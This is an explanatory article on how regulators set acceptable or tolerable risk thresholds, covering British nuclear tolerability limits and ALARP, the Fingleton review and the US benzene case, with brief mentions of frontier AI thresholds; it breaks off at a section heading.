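# Acceptable risk in regulation: who sets the threshold, how experts inform it and why regulated parties dispute it

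## What acceptable risk means and how a threshold is made

Acceptable risk is the level of risk that a body with the authority to decide allows without demanding further reduction. The idea matters wherever a useful activity can kill or injure people and nobody can make it perfectly safe. Examples include nuclear power stations, industrial chemicals, airliners, research on dangerous microbes and, in the last few years, the most capable artificial intelligence systems. A regulator could bring the risk to zero only by banning the activity, so if the activity is allowed, someone has to decide how much risk is low enough. Engineers, psychologists, lawyers and economists have argued since at least the 1960s about who should decide and how.

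Risk here means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two international standards. The safety standard defines risk in this way, while the general standard for organisations defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include unexpected gains. Regulators of dangerous technology mostly use the safety definition.

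Regulators permit a tolerable risk less freely than an acceptable one. They allow it for the sake of a benefit, provided it stays under review and whoever creates it reduces it where practicable.

Suppose a town council sets a speed limit of 30 kilometres an hour on a road past a primary school. Cars at that speed still occasionally hit children and, rarely, kill one, but the council keeps the road open because people have to get to work. If the councillors think the remaining danger is small enough to leave alone, they are treating it as acceptable. If they put up with it only because the other route is very long, and they order a crossing and a yearly count of accidents, they are treating it as tolerable. The drivers are the regulated party ("regulatee" in some of the literature), meaning whoever must obey the rule. In the industries above, this is usually a firm or a laboratory. The speed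 limit is an example of prudential regulation, which restricts an activity because it might cause harm, before any harm has occurred, and so applies even to careful drivers who have never hit anyone. (In finance, the same phrase means supervision of the soundness of banks and insurers.) Prudential rules are easy to resent because drivers are slowed down every day, while the accidents the limit prevents don't appear in any record.

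### From evidence to rule

The council decides in a few steps, and regulators of reactors or chemicals follow much the same ones. Someone identifies the hazard, in this case fast cars near small children. Someone estimates how often a collision will happen and how bad it will be, using accident records and what doctors know about impacts at different speeds. The council then compares the estimate with a criterion, which is whatever it uses to tell a risk it will allow from a risk it won't, and allows the traffic, restricts it or forbids it. If the council restricts the traffic, someone usually has to estimate the risk again, because a lower speed limit leaves a smaller risk, called the residual risk, which the council must also compare with the criterion.

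Ziosi and colleagues place the choice of criterion in the planning stage, before anyone has identified or measured the risks. This order makes sense because a regulator who sees the risk estimate first can pick a limit to suit it.

The criterion need not be a number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which covers the most capable general-purpose AI models, lists several other kinds from older industries. A firm may have to use the best available technology, get the consent of the people affected, or keep reducing the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". The advantage of a numerical limit is that two people can check it and get the same answer if they agree on the risk estimate, though often they don't.

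### Where the facts end

The standard account of how risk estimates relate to regulatory decisions comes from the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which grew out of a dispute over chemicals. In the 1970s US agencies began to regulate substances that might cause cancer, often on limited evidence, and their decisions on saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde provoked bitter disputes. Critics proposed that a separate scientific body estimate the risks instead of the regulators. Congress asked for a study, which was carried out by a committee with members from universities, a trade union, a chemical company and consulting firms.

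The committee separated risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment uses the available facts to establish how exposure to a hazard affects people's health. Risk management is the choice of what to do about it, for which the regulator also considers engineering, costs and politics. A full assessment of a chemical has four parts: whether the substance causes the harm, how the probability of harm rises with the dose, how large a dose people get, and a final description of the risk with its uncertainty. The distinction lasted, and the National Research Council's follow-up, *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), credits the 1983 volume, by then known as the "Red Book", with first codifying the approach then in use.

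The main objection to reading the scheme as a division between facts and values is that value choices also affect the risk estimate. In an invented example, 10 percent of laboratory rats develop tumours at a dose of 1,000 units, and people are exposed to 1 unit. Ignoring differences between rats and people, the risk to a person is 1 in 10,000 if risk is proportional to dose, 1 in 10 million if it rises with the square of the dose, and zero if the body copes completely with small doses. The experiment can't show which assumption is right, because detecting a risk of 1 in 10,000 directly would take at least tens of thousands of rats. The assessor therefore has to choose one. An assessor who always assumes that risk is proportional to dose may have good biological reasons, but has also made a value judgement that it is better to overstate a danger than to understate it.

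The 1983 committee recognized that both scientific judgments and policy choices may go into bridging such gaps. It called these judgments and choices "risk assessment policy" to distinguish them from the broader social and economic choices of risk management, and it blamed some of the controversy on people who blurred the two. It recommended that agencies write "inference guidelines" that state explicitly and in advance which method an assessor will use when the data are insufficient. Everyone could then see the choice and dispute it once, instead of in every case.

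The committee rejected the proposal that had prompted the study. It found no clear advantage in any one administrative structure, and it thought a separate body would respond more slowly to regulators' needs. Moving the assessors to such a body would not give them better data, and the committee considered lack of data the basic problem.

The objection seems correct, then, and the committee had largely granted it. I̶t does not make the distinction useless.

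Readers who know where the measurements stop can ask what supports the rest of a risk estimate. Beyond that point, the estimate depends on the curve chosen to extend the data, and that choice can put a chemical above or below a limit without changing the limit itself. Whoever chooses the curve therefore has some of the power to decide what risk is acceptable.

### Three ways of finding an acceptable level

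Even if everyone agrees on the estimate of the risk, the council or regulator still needs a criterion for deciding whether it is acceptable. Broadly, that criterion can come from what people already accept, what experts judge to be safe enough, or a formal weighing of costs against benefits.

*Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), by the American engineer Chauncey Starr, is the best-known attempt to infer acceptable risk from existing behaviour. Starr argued that society had arrived at acceptable balances of benefit and harm by trial, error and correction. If so, accident statistics show what people will accept, and a regulator can apply the same balance to a new technology. Starr estimated the risk of death and the money value of the benefit for activities such as motoring, flying and using electric power, and drew three tentative conclusions. The public seemed willing to accept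 voluntary risks (those people choose to run) roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The risk of death from disease seemed to serve as a psychological yardstick for other risks. The risk people would accept also seemed to rise with about the cube of the benefit, so that people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

These results spread widely, often without Starr's own caveats. Otway and Cohen (1975) repeated his analysis in *Revealed Preferences* and confirmed few of his numerical results. Starr had based the third power partly on miners' wages, which rose with the danger of the mine. But miners would be paid even in a perfectly safe mine, and when Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for the ordinary value of the work, the relation between danger and the remaining pay was nearly linear. The best fit to Starr's points was a power of 1.8 for voluntary activities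 in general and about the sixth power for involuntary ones. They fitted the involuntary curve to three points, after dropping a fourth (natural hazards) to which Starr had assigned no benefit.

The factor of 1,000 is hardly better supported, though the direction of Starr's finding looks sound. The two fitted curves cross, so the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk depends on where along the curves one compares them, and Otway and Cohen called any single figure speculative. They did think that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk are important to whether people accept it. From the late 1970s on, psychologists asked people directly and got compatible results. They found that how people rank hazards depends heavily on how much dread a hazard inspires and how uncertain it seems. When researchers repeated the study with Americans almost forty years later, the ranking had hardly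 changed, and whether a risk was voluntary and controllable affected dread more than before.

Even better data on the risks people ran would not show that they found those risks acceptable, since they may have been unaware of them or had no alternative. Car travel spread as it became safer, which Starr took as a sign that the public had weighed the risk against the benefit. Otway and Cohen pointed out that incomes rose about fourfold while motoring grew sevenfold, so perhaps more people could afford cars.

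In everyday engineering, experts set most levels of acceptable risk by judgment. To decide how strong to make a footbridge, a structural engineer consults a code of practice rather than public attitudes. Other engineers wrote that code from experience of past collapses. This method is quick and can take account of details that no statistic captures. But engineers who know how bridges fail do not necessarily know how much a town should spend to prevent failures. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) wrote in *Facts vs. Fears* that even where data are plentiful, the hard facts "can only go so far towards developing policy", and at some point somebody has to use judgment. With a new technology, experts also have few failures to learn from, and many of them may work for the regulated party.

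Formal analysis expresses the judgment in numbers. Suppose that lowering the speed limit outside the school from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour would prevent one death every ten years and add 20,000 hours a year to drivers' total travel time. That is 200,000 hours for each death prevented, or $4 million if an hour is worth $20. Economists compare this cost with the value of a statistical life, which they calculate by scaling up what people will pay to remove small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $400 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, the value is $4 million, and the benefit of the lower limit equals its cost.

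The attraction is consistency. *Risk Within Reason*, a 1990 article on how society manages threats to life, contains the complaint that *Risk Within Reason* is best known for

Society gives too much weight to unlikely but vivid dangers, such as terrorism or traces of carcinogens, and too little to cars and diet. Comparing every risk on one scale can help identify these errors.

Value judgments remain, though, in the prices put on an hour and on a death. They also remain in the adding up, because the drivers gain the hours while the children bear the risk, and a single total hides that. Estimates of the benefit can also vary widely. Starr put the yearly benefit of electric power at about $1,000 for each American by asking how much national income would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen got about $100 from the output of the utilities themselves, and did not claim that either figure was the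 right one. Koessler and colleagues list three trade-offs that anyone setting an acceptable level of risk has to handle: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and what to do about uncertainty in all of it.

Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) examined these methods for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, which was followed by their book *Acceptable Risk* in 1981. They concluded that no method is free of values. A regulator who adopts one has already taken a position, for instance that past behaviour or professional judgement deserves respect. They also argued that the usual question is badly put, because people accept options, not risks. Parents who tolerate traffic past a school, for example, have accepted a road that leads to jobs and shops over the available detours. If the town builds a bypass,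 the same traffic can become unacceptable even though the risk has not changed.

If that is right, no single number can mark acceptable risk everywhere. Fischhoff later cited the US Environmental Protection Agency's view that no fixed level of risk is acceptable in all cases. Regulators still set numbers, partly because assessing every factory afresh is slow. Koessler and colleagues also argue that a limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to convince itself that its current level of risk is acceptable. A numerical threshold is probably best understood as a decision made in advance about a typical set of options, so it can go out of date when those options change.

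### Reading the numbers

According to Koessler and colleagues, British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable. At that limit, an average of one in every 10,000 people exposed would die each year, and a person exposed for a life of 70 years would have about a 1 in 140 chance of dying from it. *Risk Within Reason* gives the yearly chance of dying of a stroke as about 1 in 2,000, five times the nuclear limit.

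A risk threshold depends on the period it covers as well as the odds. US regulators of carcinogens have often used "one in a million" over a lifetime of exposure. According to an article on the economics website Econlib, that figure came from the Food and Drug Administration's search for a number that was essentially zero, and each of us has roughly the same chance of dying in any given hour. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 a year, added up over 70 years, is about 7,000 times laxer than one in a million over a lifetime. Comparing the odds without the periods would give a factor of only 100.

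All of this concerns individual risk, the chance that one particular person comes to harm. Societal risk is the chance of an event that harms many people at once, and a limit on individual risk does not control it. Imagine two factories, each with 10,000 neighbours. One kills one neighbour every year. The other normally kills nobody, but each year it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an explosion that kills all its neighbours. The risk to each neighbour is the same, 1 in 10,000 a year, and so is the average number of deaths. Few people would regard the factories as equally acceptable. The explosion would destroy a whole town, and the regulator could learn almost nothing about the risk from fifty years without one, because the chance of an explosion in that time is only about half of 1 percent.

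For this reason some regulators set a separate criterion for large accidents. Frank Farmer, a British nuclear safety official, proposed judging a reactor by the whole range of its possible accidents, from frequent small ones to rare large ones, with a permitted frequency for each size. In its simplest form, his rule requires frequency multiplied by consequence to stay below a constant, so the permitted frequency halves when the consequence doubles. This gives every death the same weight, however many people die in the same accident. A regulator who thinks a catastrophe is worse than the sum of its deaths can require frequency to fall faster than consequence rises. How much faster is another value judgment that can't be derived from accident records.

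All these kinds of limits are risk thresholds, meaning limits on the likelihood and severity of a harm. Estimates of AI's risks are still unreliable, so two substitutes have come into use. A capability threshold limits what an AI model can do. A compute threshold limits the amount of computation used to train a model, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger.

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds. In practice, a court, a professional body or the regulated party itself may set one first. For any threshold, it therefore helps to know who set it, what estimate of the risk they used, which benefits they weighed against that risk, and who objected.

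## How Britain set tolerable risk for nuclear power

The British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year originated in the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The Central Electricity Generating Board, the state-owned company that ran the power stations of England and Wales, applied in the early 1980s to build the reactor on the Suffolk coast, and the government held the inquiry under Sir Frank Layfield. Any reactor also needed a licence from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of safety at work, whose Nuclear Installations Inspectorate examined each design. According to HSE's 1992 revision of the inspectors' assessment principles, Layfield noticed that the company's design criteria differed from those principles. In his 1986 report he recommended removing the avoidable differences. He also thought that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, but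 that the public knew too little about nuclear regulation to form an opinion. He said HSE should publish guidelines on how much risk workers and the public should tolerate from nuclear power.

The result was HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which HSE described as a new way to treat the subject. HSE held that experts owe the public good advice, but that the people who bear a risk should have a say in whether it is tolerable. Until then, by HSE's account, people had tended to let experts judge the size of industrial risks. Many experts doubted that the public could understand such uncertain figures, and some said openly that most people only wanted to believe there was no risk at all.

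The energy secretary counted replies to the consultation from 24 organisations and individuals, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, for 27 July 1988. That was too few to represent public opinion. The barrister Michael Barnes gave the document closer scrutiny at the next inquiry, into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point in Somerset. He broadly accepted HSE's account of the risks but proposed stricter limits. HSE answered him in a revised edition in 1992. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which has since taken over HSE's nuclear work, gave the same limits for the public as that edition in a 2020 document quoted by Koessler and colleagues.

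### Where the numbers came from

HSE divided risks into three bands. Above an upper limit, a risk is intolerable, and nothing in ordinary circumstances can justify it. Below a lower limit, it is broadly acceptable, and the regulator need not ask for improvements as long as the operator keeps the risk that low. Between the limits, the operator may run the risk only after making it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The upper limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. The lower limit is 1 in a million a year.

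HSE based the workers' limit on accident statistics for the most dangerous work that large groups of people in Britain ordinarily did. Miners at the coalface, roofers and offshore oil workers ran a risk of death of around 1 in 1,000 a year. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots ran a higher risk. This is Starr's method of inferring acceptable risk from existing behaviour, and it has the same weakness, since a miner may have taken the job because there was no other work nearby.

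To apply the limit to radiation, HSE had to estimate how many deaths a given dose would cause. It assumed that any dose carries some risk, in proportion to its size. It put the risk at 5 fatal cancers per 100,000 people for each millisievert, a unit of dose. (People in Britain received about 2 millisieverts a year from natural sources.) At that rate, 20 millisieverts a year carries a risk of 1 in 1,000. The average nuclear worker received about 1 millisievert a year, for a risk of 1 in 20,000. But the legal maximum was still 50 millisieverts, for a risk of 1 in 400, well inside the intolerable band. International experts had recently revised their estimate of the harm from radiation, which made the old dose limit too lax even though the number of deaths considered tolerable had not changed. HSE's parent commission had just issued guidance that would in effect hold workers to 20 millisieverts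 a year.

HSE set the limit for the public at 1 in 10,000 a year, a tenth of the limit for workers. Workers know about the risk and have some choice about taking it, whereas a plant's neighbours have no choice, and some of them are unusually vulnerable. These are good reasons for a stricter limit, but they don't explain why it should be ten times stricter rather than five or fifty. HSE remarked that the public limit happened to equal the average yearly chance of dying in a traffic accident.

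Barnes wanted a risk limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the most that anyone should tolerate from any large industrial plant, but adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations because they could broadly achieve it. The benchmark therefore reflects technical feasibility as much as the risk that people living nearby would accept. Barnes also proposed an average risk of 1 in 5,000 for workers at a plant, but HSE declined to make this a regulatory standard. It pointed out that an operator could lower the average by including office staff, without making anyone safer.

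The lower limit is a risk of death of 1 in a million a year, roughly the chance of being fatally electrocuted at home. It rests on HSE's view that a risk this small does not worry people or change their behaviour, provided that they get some benefit and somebody takes proper precautions.

None of these figures limits the chance of a single accident that kills hundreds of people. To judge what chance would be tolerable, HSE looked at two non-nuclear dangers on the Thames. After safety improvements at the industrial complex on Canvey Island, analysts put the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties at about 1 in 5,000 a year. The designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the chance of a tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE inferred that 1 in 1,000 a year was perhaps the highest chance of disaster that society would tolerate when it could hardly avoid the risk. Society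 might well demand a lower chance for nuclear power, which it could choose to do without.

In 1988 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) suggested a limit for a whole programme of modern reactors of one considerable accident in 10,000 years. By 1992 it thought such a limit difficult or impossible to fix, because nobody knew what the future designs would be and companies would propose stations one at a time. It preferred a limit for each plant. But twenty similar reactors that each meet a limit carry about twenty times the risk of one, and HSE left the total risk to a very broad judgement. It also largely set aside the 35 or so existing reactors, many of which were designed before modern methods of estimating risk. HSE described the danger from them as one that in effect "exists and is accepted".

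### As low as reasonably practicable

Most plants are well below the upper limit, so an operator's duties depend mainly on ALARP. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Coal Board argued that it would cost too much to shore up every roadway in its mines. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The employer may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

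An ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a precaution as long as it costs no more than it is worth, but the Edwards test also requires employers to take some precautions that cost more than they are worth. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applies this duty to employers generally, with the words "so far as is reasonably practicable". The European Commission later argued that those words gave workers less protection than European law required, but the European Court of Justice dismissed the claim in 2007.

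HSE applies the test on a sliding scale. Just below the upper limit, an operator must keep spending until the cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk, even for a small improvement. Near the lower limit, it may not have to spend anything. HSE describes the disproportion as a multiplier on the value of the safety benefit, and the multiplier rises with the risk. But the courts had never said how large the multiplier was, and in 1992 HSE wrote that neither regulators nor firms had asked for a figure, because both saw drawbacks in regulating by arbitrary numbers.

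A simple example shows how much the multiplier matters. Suppose 1,000 workers at a plant each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year, and a new safety system would halve that risk for the 20 years the plant has left. The system would cut the number of expected deaths over that period from two (1,000 × 20 ÷ 10,000) to one.

The official value of preventing a death, which the Department of Transport used for road schemes in 1992, was £660,000. The department had deliberately chosen a value at the very bottom of the range that economists had estimated, to avoid too sharp a break with its earlier figure, and HSE regarded £660,000 as a minimum. (The department's plan was to raise the figure as incomes grew, so the same sum today would come out higher.)

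With a multiplier of 1, the employer must spend up to £660,000 on the safety system, or £33 per worker per year. With a multiplier of 10, the limit is £6.6 million, or £330 per worker per year. If the system costs £3 million, the employer must buy it only if the multiplier is above about 4.5. People who agree about the risk, the cost and the value of a life could therefore still disagree about what the law requires if they use different multipliers.

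Fixing the multiplier would limit the total an employer had to spend. A second measure that halved the remaining risk would prevent only half a death, so it would justify half as much money as the first. Removing the risk entirely would prevent two deaths, so at a multiplier of 10 the employer would have to spend at most £13.2 million in total. For the same workers at a risk of 1 in a million, doing so would justify at most £132,000 at the same multiplier. Few changes to a nuclear plant cost so little, which is a practical reason for a regulator to stop asking for further reductions at the lower limit.

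The calculation also depends on when people die. Radiation mostly kills through cancers that appear decades after exposure. If the employer discounts future benefits at 3 or 4 percent a year, as economists often do, preventing a death 20 years from now is worth only about half as much as preventing one today. HSE thought this reasonable for people now alive, partly because a fatal accident at work typically shortens its victim's life by more than twice as many years as a radiation-induced cancer. It was more doubtful about discounting harm to people not yet born.

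### What the safety analysis contributes

The example assumes that the risk is known. Roofers fall often enough for statisticians to count the deaths, but serious reactor accidents are so rare that engineers have to calculate their probability from the failure rates of the parts. In this method, called probabilistic safety assessment, engineers list every fault they can think of that could start an accident and trace the sequences of events that could follow, including operator mistakes. A single design yields many thousands of these sequences. They then estimate how likely each step is, mostly from records of similar equipment, and multiply the probabilities along each sequence.

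In a simplified example from HSE, the main pumps that feed water to the boilers might fail once in 100 years. The reactor should then shut itself down, and the shutdown system might fail once in 100,000 attempts. The chance of both failures in a year is 1 in 10 million, which the inspectors would regard as low enough. Next they would ask what happens if the reactor shuts down but the emergency pumps fail to cool it. If that were too likely, they would probably insist on a second set of emergency pumps. And if one power cut could stop both sets, they might want one set to run on steam.

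Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if the failures are independent. If whatever stopped the main pumps always disabled the shutdown system too, the chance of both would be 1 in 100 a year instead of 1 in 10 million. Analysts look for such common causes and include the ones they find in the calculation.

Risk analysts have trouble estimating how often operators will misunderstand what a plant is doing. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators misread their instruments and switched off the emergency cooling. At Chernobyl in 1986, the staff removed one safety device after another to run a test. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) admitted that such errors were too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency at a particular plant, although analysts could judge which of two plants was better protected against them. Analysts also could not be sure they had foreseen every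 fault or every kind of deliberate interference. Software reliability was hard to estimate too, because nobody can test a complex program on every possible input. In 1992 HSE would not accept that a computerised safety system would fail less often than about once in every 10,000 times it was needed, and it insisted on a simpler, hardwired backup.

HSE judged that human factors of this kind would raise the probability of a large release of radioactivity by less than a factor of ten. This estimate was the opinion of experienced engineers, not a measurement. The inspectors' target was no more than one large release in 10 million years of reactor operation, as far as reasonably practicable. But HSE said it could claim only that the chance for modern designs was "significantly lower than 1 in 100,000" a year, a ceiling 100 times higher than the target. The analysis seems more useful for finding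 weak points in a design than for proving whether a plant meets a limit. HSE warned readers not to take the figures literally and saw the systematic examination of the design as the main benefit.

A good result therefore helps an operator show that its risks are ALARP, but the operator still has to make the rest of the argument. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA results* is part of the safety submission for the UK EPR, the type of reactor now under construction at Hinkley Point. It compares the calculated risks with targets set at the broadly acceptable level. According to the regulator's guidance, which EDF cites, meeting those targets can be important support for the claim that risks are ALARP.

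Costs are also hard to estimate. HSE reported in 1992 that its nuclear inspectors had found only limited use for calculations like the one about the 1,000 workers. An inspector assessing a design usually raises a problem instead of ordering a particular change. The designers then alter several things at once, and nobody can say how much of the cost was for safety. Much of the cost information also comes from the firm that would have to pay, which has a reason to exaggerate.

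### From reactors to every workplace

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the framework to all the risks that HSE regulated. HSE had published a draft for consultation in 1999 and received more than 150 responses. Most were favourable, and HSE reported that nobody had identified an area where its criteria for tolerable risk would cause difficulties.

In the broader framework, numbers mattered less, and HSE proposed them for only a few kinds of risk, such as accidental deaths. It expected employers to start from good practice, meaning the recognised standard precautions for a given hazard, whatever their own risk estimates showed. A factory owner who calculates that an unguarded machine will kill someone once in ten million years still has to fit the guard. This seems sensible, given how uncertain such calculations are.

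HSE stressed that the document explained its own decisions and was not guidance for firms. Industry nevertheless widely uses it to set risk criteria, as the risk consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues note in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

### The dispute over where to stop

Nuclear developers and operators complain that ALARP has no clear stopping point. An engineer can nearly always think of one more improvement, and without an agreed multiplier it is hard to prove that the last one was enough. The duty also continues below the lower limit, because the statute applies to small risks as well as large ones. "Broadly acceptable" only describes the level at which a regulator will normally stop asking for more, so a cautious operator may keep spending below it.

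In February 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce to look for faster and cheaper ways to build without compromising safety. The economist John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading, led it. In its interim report that August, the taskforce said that many people it consulted wanted a fresh look at how firms and regulators interpret "reasonably practicable" (Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, 2025). They thought the current interpretation added cost and delay by encouraging risk aversion and making people reluctant to challenge decisions.

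In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the final report published that November, Fingleton (2025) called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. He wrote that regulators frequently made costly decisions out of proportion to the risk, partly because the system punishes failure but cannot reward success. He also blamed the industry, because much of it is close to a monopoly and firms have little financial reason to cut costs or contest excessive demands. If he is right, some of the overspending blamed on regulators happens because operators don't challenge what regulators ask for.

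The most important of the 47 recommendations for this dispute is that the government, instead of individual regulators, should define a national standard for tolerable risk as a benchmark for applying ALARP. Fingleton also proposed a Commission for Nuclear Regulation to make the final decision on major questions. It would hear from regulators, industry and others, in public where security allows.

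The report does not make clear how much of Britain's extra cost comes from ALARP. The taskforce accepted that regulation was not the only cause of delay and overspending. It took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. To let people speak openly, it also left references to the consultation responses and the evidence behind its case studies out of the main text, so outsiders can't easily check them.

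The argument about who should decide looks stronger. HSE had written in 1992 that Parliament and the public, not the regulators, should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks. But a national standard would not necessarily give operators their stopping point. The complaint in the interim report was about the meaning of "reasonably practicable" in the band between the limits, and ministers could restate both limits without settling that. To settle it, they would have to fix the multiplier or end the duty at the lower limit.

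Either change could affect industries far beyond nuclear power, because the same test applies to employers in general. On the day the report came out, the lawyer Lloyd Nail wrote in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (2025) that one of the report's recommendations had important consequences for health and safety regulation well outside the nuclear industry. Nail also noted that the UK's highest court had examined the gross disproportion test in 2011.

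Regulators have reasons to leave the test open. HSE dislikes arbitrary numbers, and it also depends on firms for many of its cost estimates. If it published a multiplier, a firm could work out exactly how high an estimate had to be to avoid a precaution. HSE was already reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001, before the taskforce reported. In a notice updated in June 2025, it said it did not intend to change the principles of the tolerability framework. Fingleton sensed that both regulators and industry were very willing to accept reform, so long as it came from the top of government.

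The government responded quickly. The chancellor accepted all the recommendations in principle at the Budget that same month. According to Policy Exchange's *Fingleton Review Comment* (2025), the prime minister went further in early December, promising to legislate and to extend the approach to other infrastructure. An implementation plan followed about three months after the final report. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that the Treasury said it would immediately put one lead regulator in place for nuclear projects. That should reduce the overlap between agencies, but it does not specify how much an operator should spend on safety. World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the target for completing all the reforms, if Parliament passes the legislation in time.

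## The benzene case and the test of significant risk

British law makes an employer weigh each precaution against the risk it removes. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 instead requires the Secretary of Labor to set the standard for toxic substances at work that best ensures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers material harm to health, even after a working lifetime of exposure. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which writes the standards, had to decide what this meant for chemicals that cause cancer. The Supreme Court ruled on OSHA's benzene standard in 1980.

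### A carcinogen with no known safe level

Benzene, a component of petrol, is a liquid that evaporates easily. Manufacturers use it to make solvents, detergents and pesticides. In the 1970s more than a million Americans breathed small amounts of it at work. The legal limit was 10 parts of benzene per million parts of air (ppm), averaged over an eight-hour day, which OSHA had adopted in 1971 from a private standards body. OSHA's research arm, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), thought this limit low enough to prevent the non-cancerous blood diseases that benzene causes.

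In 1976 NIOSH declared the link between benzene and leukaemia proven. The next year it reported at least five times the expected rate of leukaemia among people who had worked in the 1940s at two Ohio plants making Pliofilm, a rubber-based wrapping film. But nobody had measured each worker's exposure, and the air in parts of the plants had at times held hundreds of ppm. The study was good evidence that high exposure to benzene causes leukaemia, but it couldn't show the effect of exposure to 10 ppm.

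OSHA thought it didn't need to know whether benzene was dangerous at 10 ppm, because its policy was to assume that a carcinogen has no safe level unless someone demonstrates one, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. It cut the benzene limit to 1 ppm on that basis in February 1978. When it proposed the rule, it asked for comments on whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible limit, but not on whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

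The assumption had scientific support. Some scientists held that a single molecule could start a cancer by damaging a cell's DNA. Industry witnesses replied that the body may detoxify the molecule, repair the damage or destroy the altered DNA before a tumour develops. Several scientists on both sides agreed that each person probably has a dose below which benzene will not cause cancer, but this dose seems to vary greatly from person to person and nobody could calculate it. Even the industry's witnesses accepted that only zero exposure would protect every worker with certainty. Companies therefore could not give OSHA the proof of a safe level that it asked for.

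OSHA estimated that companies would have to spend $266 million on equipment, about $200 million on first-year operating costs and $34 million a year after that. About 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene as a result. Most of them made tyres and other rubber goods, and the initial cost in that industry was about $1,390 a worker. In the refineries that produced benzene, it was $82,000 for each of 300 workers.

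The American Petroleum Institute and other industry groups challenged the rule in court, arguing that OSHA had to quantify the costs and benefits and show that they were roughly in proportion. An industry witness used a dose-response curve, which relates dose to the chance of harm, to estimate that the lower limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. At that rate, the recurring costs alone would be about $100 million per death prevented. OSHA answered that the exposure records were too poor to support such a curve, and that it had to choose the most protective feasible limit in any case.

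The industry's estimate of two deaths in six years covered only about 30,000 workers, so each worker's risk was about 1 in 90,000 a year, or 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career. The British Health and Safety Executive would have placed that risk between its upper and lower limits. The risk was therefore not negligible even on the industry's own estimate, although that estimate made the rule look very expensive.

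### The Supreme Court's test

Five of the nine justices voted against the rule, but no single explanation had five votes. In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Stevens (1980) wrote for a plurality, the largest group that agreed on its reasons. The Act defines a standard as something "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe employment. Stevens reasoned that a new standard is necessary only if the workplace is unsafe, and that safe doesn't mean free of risk, since few people would call driving a car unsafe. Before OSHA lowers a limit, it must therefore find that exposure under the existing limit poses a significant risk, and that the change would reduce it. OSHA has to show that this is more likely than not, and companies don't have to prove that a level is safe.

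He also worried about how far OSHA's policy could reach. NIOSH had published a list of 2,415 suspected workplace carcinogens, and OSHA could have imposed the lowest feasible limit on any proven carcinogen without asking whether anyone was in much danger. He pointed out that OSHA had not followed its own logic. Some unions thought at least some industries could get well below 1 ppm, but OSHA applied a single limit to all of them, largely because it was easier to administer.

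Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly be insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour significant. He left OSHA to judge the risks in between and said that the test was not a "mathematical straitjacket".

The two examples are not directly comparable, because the one-in-a-billion risk comes from a single drink of water and the one-in-a-thousand risk comes from regular exposure. Somebody who drinks five glasses of water a day for 70 years takes about 128,000 drinks. At one in a billion each, the total risk is about 1 in 8,000, or about an eighth of one in a thousand. The one-in-a-thousand example has proved more useful, and people commonly judge OSHA's limits by whether they leave a risk above that level over a working life.

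Stevens left OSHA considerable freedom. It could use cautious assumptions that overstate the danger if reputable scientists supported them. He also agreed with the dissenters that deciding whether a given risk is significant is largely a matter of policy. He thought OSHA's mistake was to skip the question of how large the risk was.

The other two justices in the majority went further. Lewis Powell thought OSHA also had to show a reasonable relationship between costs and benefits, although he would not have required the agency to put a number on every risk. William Rehnquist thought the choice between statistical lives and industrial resources belonged to Congress, which had unconstitutionally passed it to the Secretary of Labor.

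### The dissent and the cotton dust case

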